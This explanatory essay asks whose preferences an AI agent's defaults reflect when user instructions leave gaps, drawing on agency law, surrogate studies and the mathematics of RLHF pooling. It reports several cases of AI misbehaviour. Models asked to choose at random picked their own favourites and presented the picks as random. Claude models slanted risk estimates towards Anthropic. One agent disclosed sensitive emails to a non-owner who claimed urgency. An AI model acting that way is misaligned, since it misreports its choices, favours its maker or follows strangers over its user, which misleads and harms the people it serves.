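# Whose preferences an AI agent's defaults encode

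## When an AI agent chooses what its user left open

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text) with tools that let it take actions such as searching for flights, filling in forms, editing files and making payments. People give such agents brief instructions, as they would a human assistant, and leave many details open. The agent decides these details, often with little information about what the user would have chosen. According to a common claim, because the agent has no stake of its own in the outcome, its choices reflect the pooled preferences of the people who rated its answers during training and of the company that built it, rather than the user's.

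In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) test whether people convey their preferences better through choices or through written instructions. In one of their examples, a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne, Australia, to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wished to avoid but never ruled out, and it may buy a nonrefundable ticket, which makes the mistake expensive to undo. Ellis and Huang point out that this can happen even if the agent has no preferences of its own, because the traveller did not, or could not, put every preference into words.

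### The gaps in a cheap flight

Besides layovers and refunds, the traveller did not specify a date, a one-way or return ticket, or which of the airports that serve Washington to use. The traveller also did not say whether "cheapest" includes a checked bag, whether the agent may route the trip through a country where the traveller needs a transit visa, or whether it should buy now or watch the fare for a day or two. The agent settles nearly all of these questions when it books a ticket, whether or not anyone has asked them.

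Each such point is a gap, meaning something that the user's instruction leaves open and the delegate must settle to complete the task. A delegate is anyone who acts for another person. Here, the delegate is an AI agent acting for its user.

People who act for others often have to decide things their instructions leave open. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who has to send a document by overnight mail but hasn't been told which courier to use. Agency law, the law of acting on another's behalf, handles this through implied authority, which lets delegates do what they reasonably understand the job to need. Given a limit of $100 and a 10 a.m. deadline, a delegate who picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has had problems lately probably stays within that authority. A delegate who spends $150 exceeds it and may owe the extra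 $50. A software agent wouldn't owe the money itself, but it faces the same problem, because nobody can list every acceptable action in advance in a complicated setting.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on incomplete instructions, sorts gaps by what is missing: the goal (what the finished task should look like), the context (which sources, accounts or objects to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do, or may do only with approval). An instruction can omit any of these or leave it ambiguous. The traveller omitted the date and was ambiguous about the airport. Whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable fare without checking back is a gap in the constraints, and probably the costliest gap in the request.

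Users leave some choices open deliberately and others because they never considered them. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a classification of how software handles what people want, covers both. If a traveller does not mind which airport they use, the agent's choice overrides no preference. But a traveller who never thought about refunds may have a strong preference about them, and may discover it only when the trip is cancelled.

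Read literally, a request for the cheapest flight leaves the agent no choice but to take the lowest fare, even if it comes with a thirty-hour layover. Few travellers mean that. They haven't said how much they would pay to avoid an hour of waiting, and the literal reading sets that amount at zero. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several, and a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also respect standards that users wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they already use. This guidance is sensible, but an agent following it would still have to estimate how many dollars an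 hour of waiting is worth to the traveller.

### Filling, asking and stopping

When a request leaves something open, the agent can decide for itself, ask the user, or stop with the task unfinished. If it decides for itself, it can do so openly or silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long research tasks, sorts responses to incomplete requests into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed. Users can correct an assumption the agent states, but they discover an unstated one, if at all, only after the agent has acted on it, for example by making a booking.

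OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), that company's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, contained a worked example close to the traveller's. A user asks for a business trip from San Francisco to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sends a plan that includes "I'll assume you prefer non-stop" and a budget of $4,000, and it invites corrections in the same message. But OpenAI also told its models to avoid trivial questions and to presume that users have "goals and preferences similar to an average, reasonable human being". An agent that asks therefore still has discretion, because it chooses which preferences to ask about. It might confirm non-stop flights but not mention refunds. Giving users a control for every open value doesn't help much either. *How Systems Treat Intent* describes an animation tool that turns whatever the user's request left open into sliders, but each slider still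 needs a starting value.

An agent's default is what it does when its user has left a choice open and nothing about that user indicates a different choice. Developers use the word in nearly the same sense. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or developer has specified no preference, and Askell and colleagues use the word for how Claude behaves "absent other instructions". Asking the user or stopping can also be a default. One reason OpenAI gives for writing some defaults down is that a model would be less predictable if it had to derive each one afresh from general principles.

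A default is different from an instruction. If the traveller writes "no stop longer than four hours", an agent that obeys is acting only on the traveller's preference. The distinction is less clear when the instruction comes from the operator, Anthropic's term for the business that offers the agent to the public. Askell and colleagues treat an operator's instruction as a change to Claude's defaults. For the traveller, it works just like a default, since the traveller did not write it and may not be able to see it.

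Defaults differ from errors, which get wrong something the instruction settled, such as booking Tuesday when the traveller said Monday. A default may suit the user badly, but it violates no instruction. OpenAI separated slips in execution, such as a wrong medication dose, from misunderstandings, such as deleting every file when the user says "clean up my desktop". Misunderstandings are harder to tell apart from poor defaults. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified only when the request and the available context together fail to single out one course of action. By that definition, an agent that books a day when the traveller is in hospital has misread the situation if it had the traveller's calendar open, and has guessed if it had no calendar.

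A user cannot persuade an agent to reverse a refusal. OpenAI lets users and developers override defaults but not hard rules. A hint is enough to override some defaults. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice implicitly lifts the default against swearing. Other defaults, such as objectivity, change only with an explicit instruction. A hint should presumably be enough to change a default preference for short layovers.

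### How a model comes to have defaults

Probably no developer has written a rule for layovers out of Melbourne. The agent's tendency builds up over several stages, most of which serve other purposes.

The developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books and web pages. Riedl and Desai note that the collection includes travel itineraries and product reviews, so the model learns how people write about trips. Without further training, it would continue a text in whatever way its sources make likely.

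All training after this point is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample requests. If the itineraries in those responses mostly have one short stop, the model's own itineraries will tend to have one too.

Then come comparisons. Raters, the people whom a developer pays or asks to judge answers, see several answers to one request and mark which is better. Records of these judgements are preference data. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into four steps:

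1. Raters rank different answers by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm.
2. Where several raters judged the same answer, the developer combines their rankings, by a rule whose mathematics turns out to matter.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from the results to give any answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Some methods train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. In others, as Riedl and Desai explain, a second AI system, rather than people, makes the comparisons. A rater who never saw a flight from Melbourne can still affect which one an agent chooses. For example, someone who preferred the hotel suggestion that put comfort ahead of price may also have changed the scores for flights.

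Developers also write behaviour documents, like the two already quoted, and train models to follow them. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude critiques and revises its own answers against Anthropic's constitution during training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text to make training data and rank responses. Anthropic may supplement the constitution with guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice and tool integrations. The company's written views therefore reach the model without passing through human raters.

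OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks for good judgement in situations that instructions do not explicitly address. The revision changes some defaults and removes much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the older examples remain a fair guide. Both versions describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully match the document, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because training can teach unintended habits.

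Other influences come after training. The operator can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. A travel site, for example, might tell its agent to show refundable fares first. The software around the model determines which tools the agent has and how it can ask the user questions, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) attributes part of an agent's readiness to ask to that software.

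Finally, the agent may know something about the traveller from the conversation, custom instructions or a memory of earlier sessions. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on how such evidence should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. If the memory shows that the traveller once accepted a fourteen-hour stop to save $80, the agent should set its default aside. If the memory is empty, the earlier stages determine the choice.

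### The argument

These terms let us state the common claim as an argument with five premises. In premise 2, a delegate has a stake when the outcome makes the delegate itself better or worse off.

1. Instructions leave gaps. This is false if users, with the help of context, settle everything that matters to them before the agent acts.
2. A delegate with no stake has no interest of its own with which to fill the gaps, so the filling comes from whoever shaped it. This is false if agents do have a stake, or if the filling can be an accident that reflects nobody's preference.
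3. Raters, pooled together, and developers shaped the agent. This is false if its defaults come mainly from somewhere else, for instance from the text it first learned to predict.
4. What raters and developers prefer differs from what the user prefers. This is false if people largely agree at the gaps in question, or if the user has no preference there.
5. Users seldom notice the difference or correct it. This is false if users regularly see what the agent chose and can change it at little cost.

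Therefore the agent's defaults carry other people's preferences.

Premises 1 to 3 concern only where a default comes from. That origin would be harmless without premise 4. If the raters and the traveller all hate long layovers, the agent will avoid them regardless of whose preference it learned. Premise 5 explains why a mismatch would last, since a traveller who notices the thirty-hour stop before paying can reject it. Most of the premises can also hold to different degrees, so the argument could work for refunds but not for layovers, or for a traveller with unusual tastes but not for another traveller.

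A default that encodes strangers' preferences is not necessarily wrong, because the fact that it encodes them does not settle the moral question of whose preferences it should encode. An agent may avoid thirty-hour layovers because strangers disliked them, and nearly every traveller would want it to. An agent may also match its user's wishes perfectly and still behave badly, for example by holding five refundable seats so that the user can drop four of them at the last minute.

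Coyne shows how easily the two questions are confused by asking what raters' judgements are for. Raters may be applying the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. Their ratings may be evidence, either about some fact or about what a community thinks. Or raters may have authority, somewhat like a small legislature, which Coyne thinks would require a random or representative group and the developer's consent to accept its decisions. A rater's mark beside an itinerary could fit any of these descriptions, but the traveller stuck in the transit lounge has a different complaint under each. If the rater was standing in for the company, the complaint is about the company's taste. If the rating was evidence about travellers, it was poor evidence about this one. If the raters had authority to decide,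 the traveller can ask who chose them and whether the group included anyone like the traveller.

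## What it means for a delegate to have no stake

According to Premise 2, an agent gains and loses nothing whether its user flies through Doha or Los Angeles, so the choice must have come from the people who shaped the agent. The claim that the agent gains and loses nothing is plausible. Whether the conclusion follows depends on distinguishing a stake from a tendency and a preference, which are easily confused with it. A delegate has a tendency when it reliably makes the same choice in the same kind of case. It has a preference when it ranks outcomes in an order that stays the same when the question is reworded and that shows in its actions as well as its answers.

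### Coins, thermostats and trustees

A traveller who flips a coin to choose between two flights lets something with no stake, tendency or preference fill the gap. A bent coin that lands heads seven times in ten has a tendency, but nobody wanted it to favour heads. So the inference in premise 2 fails as it stands, because a delegate with no interest of its own can fill a gap in a way that reflects no one's preference.

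A thermostat is a better example of a delegate with no stake. In a rented flat, it firmly holds 22 degrees because the last tenant liked that temperature. It gains nothing from this, but the new tenant still lives with a stranger's preference. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a bundle of capacities that systems have to different degrees. A motion-sensitive light switch is near the bottom, and a robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room is somewhat higher. Today's AI agents are higher still, but they get most of their goals from the people who operate them. Their freedom lies in choosing sub-goals and plans, which is where the operators' instructions leave gaps.

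Human delegates with no stake in a decision still have preferences and use them. Suppose a will tells the executor, the person who carries it out, to sell a house and divide the money among three nieces, but does not say how long to wait for a good offer. An executor who inherits nothing and earns a flat fee loses nothing if the house sells cheaply, but she may still hate uncertainty and sell in the first week. The trustee of a blind trust, who invests an official's money without telling the official where it is, cannot consult the official about investments, so the trustee settles whatever the instructions leave open by their own idea of sensible investing. Trustees usually have some stake, through their fees and the risk of a lawsuit, but neither determines how many bonds to buy.

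An AI shopping agent that buys a kettle will never use it and, as far as anyone knows, has no stake in the purchase. An agent that picks the same steel kettle nine times in ten has a tendency by definition, but whether it has preferences is disputed.

### Relatives who choose for patients

Medicine offers the best-studied case of people choosing for others. When a patient cannot decide about treatment and has not named someone to decide for them, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 systematic review of how well surrogates do this. In its 16 studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, patients said what they would want in hypothetical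 cases and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. The later *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%, and includes a 1994 study in which surrogates were markedly more accurate when there had been earlier discussion.

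Raw agreement overstates how well surrogates know patients' preferences. In one scenario of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of decisions after a stroke, 96% of surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted it and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so their answers would have matched about 95% of the time even if surrogates knew nothing about their own relatives. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.18 in that scenario and -0.02 in another.

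Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule based on what most Americans say they want, which was to treat only if there was at least a 1% chance that the patient would regain the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule predicted patients' preferences correctly in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates did so in 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave relatives no advantage over a rule that ignored individual differences.

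Surrogates can guess wrong out of ignorance, so a wrong guess does not prove that their own preferences influenced them. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, which combined interviews with choice tasks, provides better evidence of that influence. Its participants believed that they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside, and the study suggests that differences in willingness to take risks may account for some of their errors. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites another study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. These surrogates also brought in their own view of what would be good for the patient.

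Relatives are an imperfect example of delegates with no stake. They do not undergo the treatment, but they grieve, and they may face years of caring for the patient. Doctors have less to lose from any one patient's outcome, yet according to Shalowitz and colleagues, several studies found them even worse than relatives at predicting what the patient wants. Having less at stake does not seem to help a delegate represent someone else's wishes more accurately.

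### What models pick when the choice is open

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the coin flip. Models first rated leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even when they had a clock tool they could have used to choose randomly. They mostly presented their picks as random. The models' own tendencies therefore influenced the choice even though the user had asked for it to be left to chance.

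Money shows the same thing with more precision. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return may vary), and made them answer with a single letter and no reasoning. They then fitted a simple utility function:

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

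Here μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. Every model was averse to risk, but β varied by a factor of nearly four. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 8% with a standard deviation of 15, and another has 12% with a standard deviation of 30. The riskier investment adds 4 points of return and 755 to R, so it has the higher utility only if β is below 4/755, or about 0.0053. GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, leans towards the riskier investment, while GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, leans towards the safer one. Both are OpenAI models, yet an investor who gave them the same vague instruction would get a different attitude to risk depending on which one was running.

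Buchanan and Foster could also train a model to come close to a chosen level of risk aversion. A developer can therefore choose this level, as the tenant chose the thermostat setting, but that doesn't mean anyone chose it for the models Buchanan and Foster tested.

Some tendencies seem not to reflect anyone's preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models were more willing to take the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They preferred professional and technical work to real estate work. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome and requests for product recommendations, which would be a problem in a shopping agent. Wang and colleagues argue that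 training objectives do not easily explain many of these patterns, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. An unexplained tendency may still have a source, perhaps in the text the model first learned from. But premise 2 needs a weaker ending: the filling comes from whatever shaped the agent, which may include both people's preferences and things that no person preferred.

### Do the tendencies add up to preferences?

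Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case that they do. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from the gift of a pet parrot to legal property rights for AIs, and asked which the model would prefer. They then looked for a single scale that would reproduce the answers. In their model each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

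P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average give 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives about 84%. The larger the language model, the better such a scale predicted its choices. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. When the models answered open questions in their own words, the largest ones named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The scale also exposed rankings that a developer would hardly choose. GPT-4o's answers implied a trade of about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

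Mazeika and colleagues had found that their results held under rephrasing and translation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead, placing the same kind of choice inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected over 1.2 million decisions from five models. The broad ordering of outcomes held, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated two of one thing as worth one of another in a bare question might treat about five as worth one in a different setting. Likewise, an agent could value an hour of waiting differently when booking a trip than when auditing expenses.

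In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an outcome improves. Anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer a better version of A to B. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed the test for an outcome and an alternative if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%. When the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time, but their choices against the alternatives often didn't reflect that ranking.

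The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. A steadily rising curve still fitted most of the data well, so the models do respond to how good an outcome is. Ajayi and colleagues dispute that the models get the fine ordering right and that larger models do it better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. Turning reasoning on helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues, however, counted cycles as Mazeika and colleagues had, and found that coherence rises with capability. Both results can be right, because a model may rank a fixed list consistently but misplace a variation on one of its items.

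The rankings a model gives when asked may also fail to predict what it does. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and those they express in long ones. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted to models' answers mispredicted how the same models played economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models kept for themselves.

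*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether models have a stake in the outcomes they prefer. The seven models' rankings of outcomes were coherent enough to predict 94% of new choices. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing competitions in which a sponsor would supposedly fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if its entry won. Judges who did not know which entry was which preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, a result that chance could explain. Telling the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve but showed no sign of working harder for outcomes they preferred. Preferences and performance were not entirely separate, however. Entries written for harmful causes were worse than those written for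 no cause, and in an exploratory experiment Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

On this evidence, models have rough preferences at best. A rough ordering is enough to make an agent favour refundable tickets fairly consistently, but it can't give a dependable figure for what an hour in Singapore airport is worth. When a choice depends on differences that fine, the setting may affect it as much as any ranking does.

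### If a model had welfare

If things could go well or badly for a model itself, it could have a stake, and premise 2 would not apply to it. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experience, though they add that it is very poorly understood. A model might have a stake even without experience, because on some theories of well-being, getting what one wants is itself a benefit, so a genuine preference would be enough. Wang and colleagues note that preferences might be a basis for claims about AI welfare, but they measure only dispositions to choose and leave consciousness aside. Even a model with welfare might be indifferent to the flight. If tedium were bad for it, it would have a stake in how many fares it had to compare, which could be another reason the search ended so early.

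### Nothing to lose

A human travel agent who books a terrible connection may lose a client, a commission or a lawsuit. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law depends on fear of such losses. It treats delegates as self-interested and uses liability to make loyalty the safer course. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so liability cannot deter it. Courts can still hold the companies involved liable, but several companies shape any one agent, and it is hard to show whose decision caused the harm.

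An agent's lack of a stake matters particularly when its instructions don't cover a decision. A human assistant about to buy a $1,400 nonrefundable ticket has a selfish reason to check first, because she will get the blame if it's wrong. The agent has no such reason, so, as Cheong and colleagues point out, developers or users must supply its caution through training, system prompts or explicit instructions. Whoever does so also decides which purchases the agent should ask about.

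A delegate that cannot want a bribe can still be corrupted. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. The agent had nothing to gain by complying, but it cannot reliably tell its owner's words from anyone else's, and its training rewards it for responding to instructions.

### Delegating to an agent with different values

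None of this makes delegation unwise. People hire financial advisers whose fees they resent, because the advisers know more than they do. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, turn this thought into a rule. They consider choices in which one either accepts a gamble or declines it. Declining pays nothing. A decision-maker errs by accepting a gamble that turns out to lose or declining one that would have won, and the cost of the error is the amount lost or forgone. The expected loss of a way of deciding, D, is

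L(D) = Σ π(ω) ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g)

The sum runs over possible states of the world ω, weighted by the probability π that the user gives each. The integral covers the gambles that D gets wrong in that state. The user's payoff from gamble g in that state is g(ω), and μ describes which gambles are likely to come up. If the user and the agent would face the same gambles, the user should delegate when L(agent) ≤ L(user).

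In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. On average it pays 2, so she always opens it, and her expected loss is 5/3, or 20/12. Bob knows more, because he sees one value that the box does not contain. But he values every payoff from opening at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. His expected loss, measured by her payoffs, is 21/12, slightly more than hers, so Alice should keep the decision.

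If Bob had Alice's tastes, his loss would be 16/12, so his knowledge reduces Alice's loss by 4/12 and his different tastes add 5/12 to it. If his tastes differed from hers by only half a point in either direction, he would make the same choices as if they matched, and she should delegate to him. Misaligned values matter to Alice only where they change a decision. Similarly, a traveller can sensibly use an agent that slightly undervalues her time, provided that it finds fares she would have missed.

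Herrmann and colleagues extend the rule to agents that can reach options their users cannot, by counting the gains from correct choices as well as the losses from errors. In another example, Bob shares Alice's beliefs and values but has access to two additional boxes, both good. That access alone justifies delegating to him. But delegating every possible decision would require near-perfect agreement with the agent's values and complete trust in its beliefs. A user with a reason to let an agent book flights may therefore have no reason to let it choose her doctor.

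Users seldom have the information they need to apply the rule. The traveller must estimate how often the agent's defaults would differ from her own choices and how much worse off each difference would leave her, and an agent that fills gaps silently gives her little evidence for either estimate. The theory also assumes a delegate that consistently maximises something. Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks may not do so. Trhlik and colleagues measured shifting exchange rates, which suggest that an agent that is safe to use for one job may have different values in the next.

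### The firm behind the agent

Bob's tastes were at least his own, whereas an AI agent can lean towards the interests of the company behind it even though the model has no stake in them. For example, the business that offers a shopping agent may collect commissions that the agent itself has no use for. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, with the user mentioning a possible investment in a named AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

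## How many raters' judgements become one default

According to Premise 3, an agent's defaults come partly from its raters' pooled judgements. Pooling calculates one score for each answer from many people's judgements about pairs of answers. When the raters disagree, the scores depend on the method of calculation as well as on the raters, and the result can differ from what most of them wanted.

### One scale for everybody

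Developers usually pool judgements with the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The developer trains the reward model, a neural network, to compute the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

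The formula has no term for who the rater is. If four raters in ten prefer the cheaper flight, the model treats them as sharing everyone else's tastes and answering with some random error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That assumption is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic, but less reasonable when they are choosing flights, because the four in ten may be frugal people who would answer the same way every time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not included in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the criterion the rater had in mind.

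A rater who judges ten times as many pairs as another also has ten times the influence, unless the developer corrects for it. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, compares this weighting with giving each person equal weight or each group its proportional share. Both alternatives reduce the bias towards prolific contributors but make the estimates noisier.

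### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a nonstop flight to a cheaper flight with one stop. The rewards that best fit these judgements differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At this stage the rewards still preserve the split among raters, because that difference corresponds to exactly 60% preferring the nonstop flight.

The next stage, in which the developer trains the main model to earn high rewards, can remove it. Left to itself, the model would learn to produce only A, since even a slightly higher reward is higher. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the model as it stood after learning from sample answers. They maximise

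average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another and λ is the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible solution, the probability of answer y becomes proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The odds of A against B are then the starting odds multiplied by (0.6/0.4)^(1/λ). With an evenly split starting model and λ = 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1.

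| Penalty strength λ | 60% prefer A, even start | 51% prefer A, even start | 60% prefer A, start gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% | 86% |

Each cell shows how often the trained model produces A. With an even start and a penalty of strength 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a penalty of 0.1, the four raters in ten who wanted the cheaper flight have almost no effect on what the model does. The raters are the same in both cases. The developer chose the penalty, and an earlier stage of training set the starting point.

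### The option that nobody ranks last

Adding a third option creates a different problem. Let A be the nonstop flight, B a flight with one short stop, and C a very cheap flight with a long layover. Sixty percent of the raters rank A first, then B, then C. The other 40% care more about price and rank B first, then C, then A. The developer has the raters compare all three pairs equally often.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
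|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the best average and gets the highest reward, although most raters put A first and A beats each rival head to head. The fitted reward for B is about 0.31 above the reward for A, which implies that B would beat A in 58% of comparisons, but in the data B wins only 40%. No single scale can reproduce all three results, and the fitted one reverses the result between A and B. If the model starts out equally likely to choose each flight and λ = 0.1, the trained model would book B, the one-stop flight, about 95% of the time.

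Ranking options by their average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which, with three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. A hundred of these raters would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry rewards always follow the Borda order if raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward model is free to give each answer any score.

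Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a tiny change in one answer's reward makes the fit neither better nor worse. That is possible only if the model's predicted average win rate for that answer equals the actual one. Since the predicted rate rises with the reward, an answer with a higher actual rate must have a higher reward.

The Borda count favours widely acceptable options. An option can win because nobody ranks it last. Critics complain that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

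The result also depends on which other options the raters see. C is nobody's first choice, but without it A would have won. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool, B comes first when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A comes first when C makes up less. Language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different wordings, so each option's share of the pool may reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote the answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to clusters of near-identical answers, though someone must still decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-identical.

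Even simplifying the data can change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers record only the majority's verdict on each pair. A then wins both its contests outright and comes first. Voting theorists call this method the Copeland rule. Raters could also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like nonstop flights falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the loss function, the formula that training minimises, as a "hidden ballot box", and raters seldom know that they are voting or which rule applies.

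### What pooling costs on average

A Borda count records which options people prefer but not how much the choice matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Users would gain 3.2 units on average if the assistant mentioned the grant, but they would vote four to one against mentioning it.

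Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only people's choices between answers can always rank those answers by average benefit. They also found that pooling does recover the ranking if, roughly, people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because one group cares about the grant far more than the other does.

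Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad the loss can get. The distortion of a training method is

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness β. A rater with a high β nearly always picks the answer she likes better, even if she likes it only slightly better.

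If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. The proof imagines a small minority that loves one option and a large majority that mildly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes every pair splits evenly, so the data contain no trace of the option that would do the most good. Standard preference training without a penalty does worse than this limit, though its distortion is never more than the square of the limit, or about 6.4 in this case. With a penalty that ties the model to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

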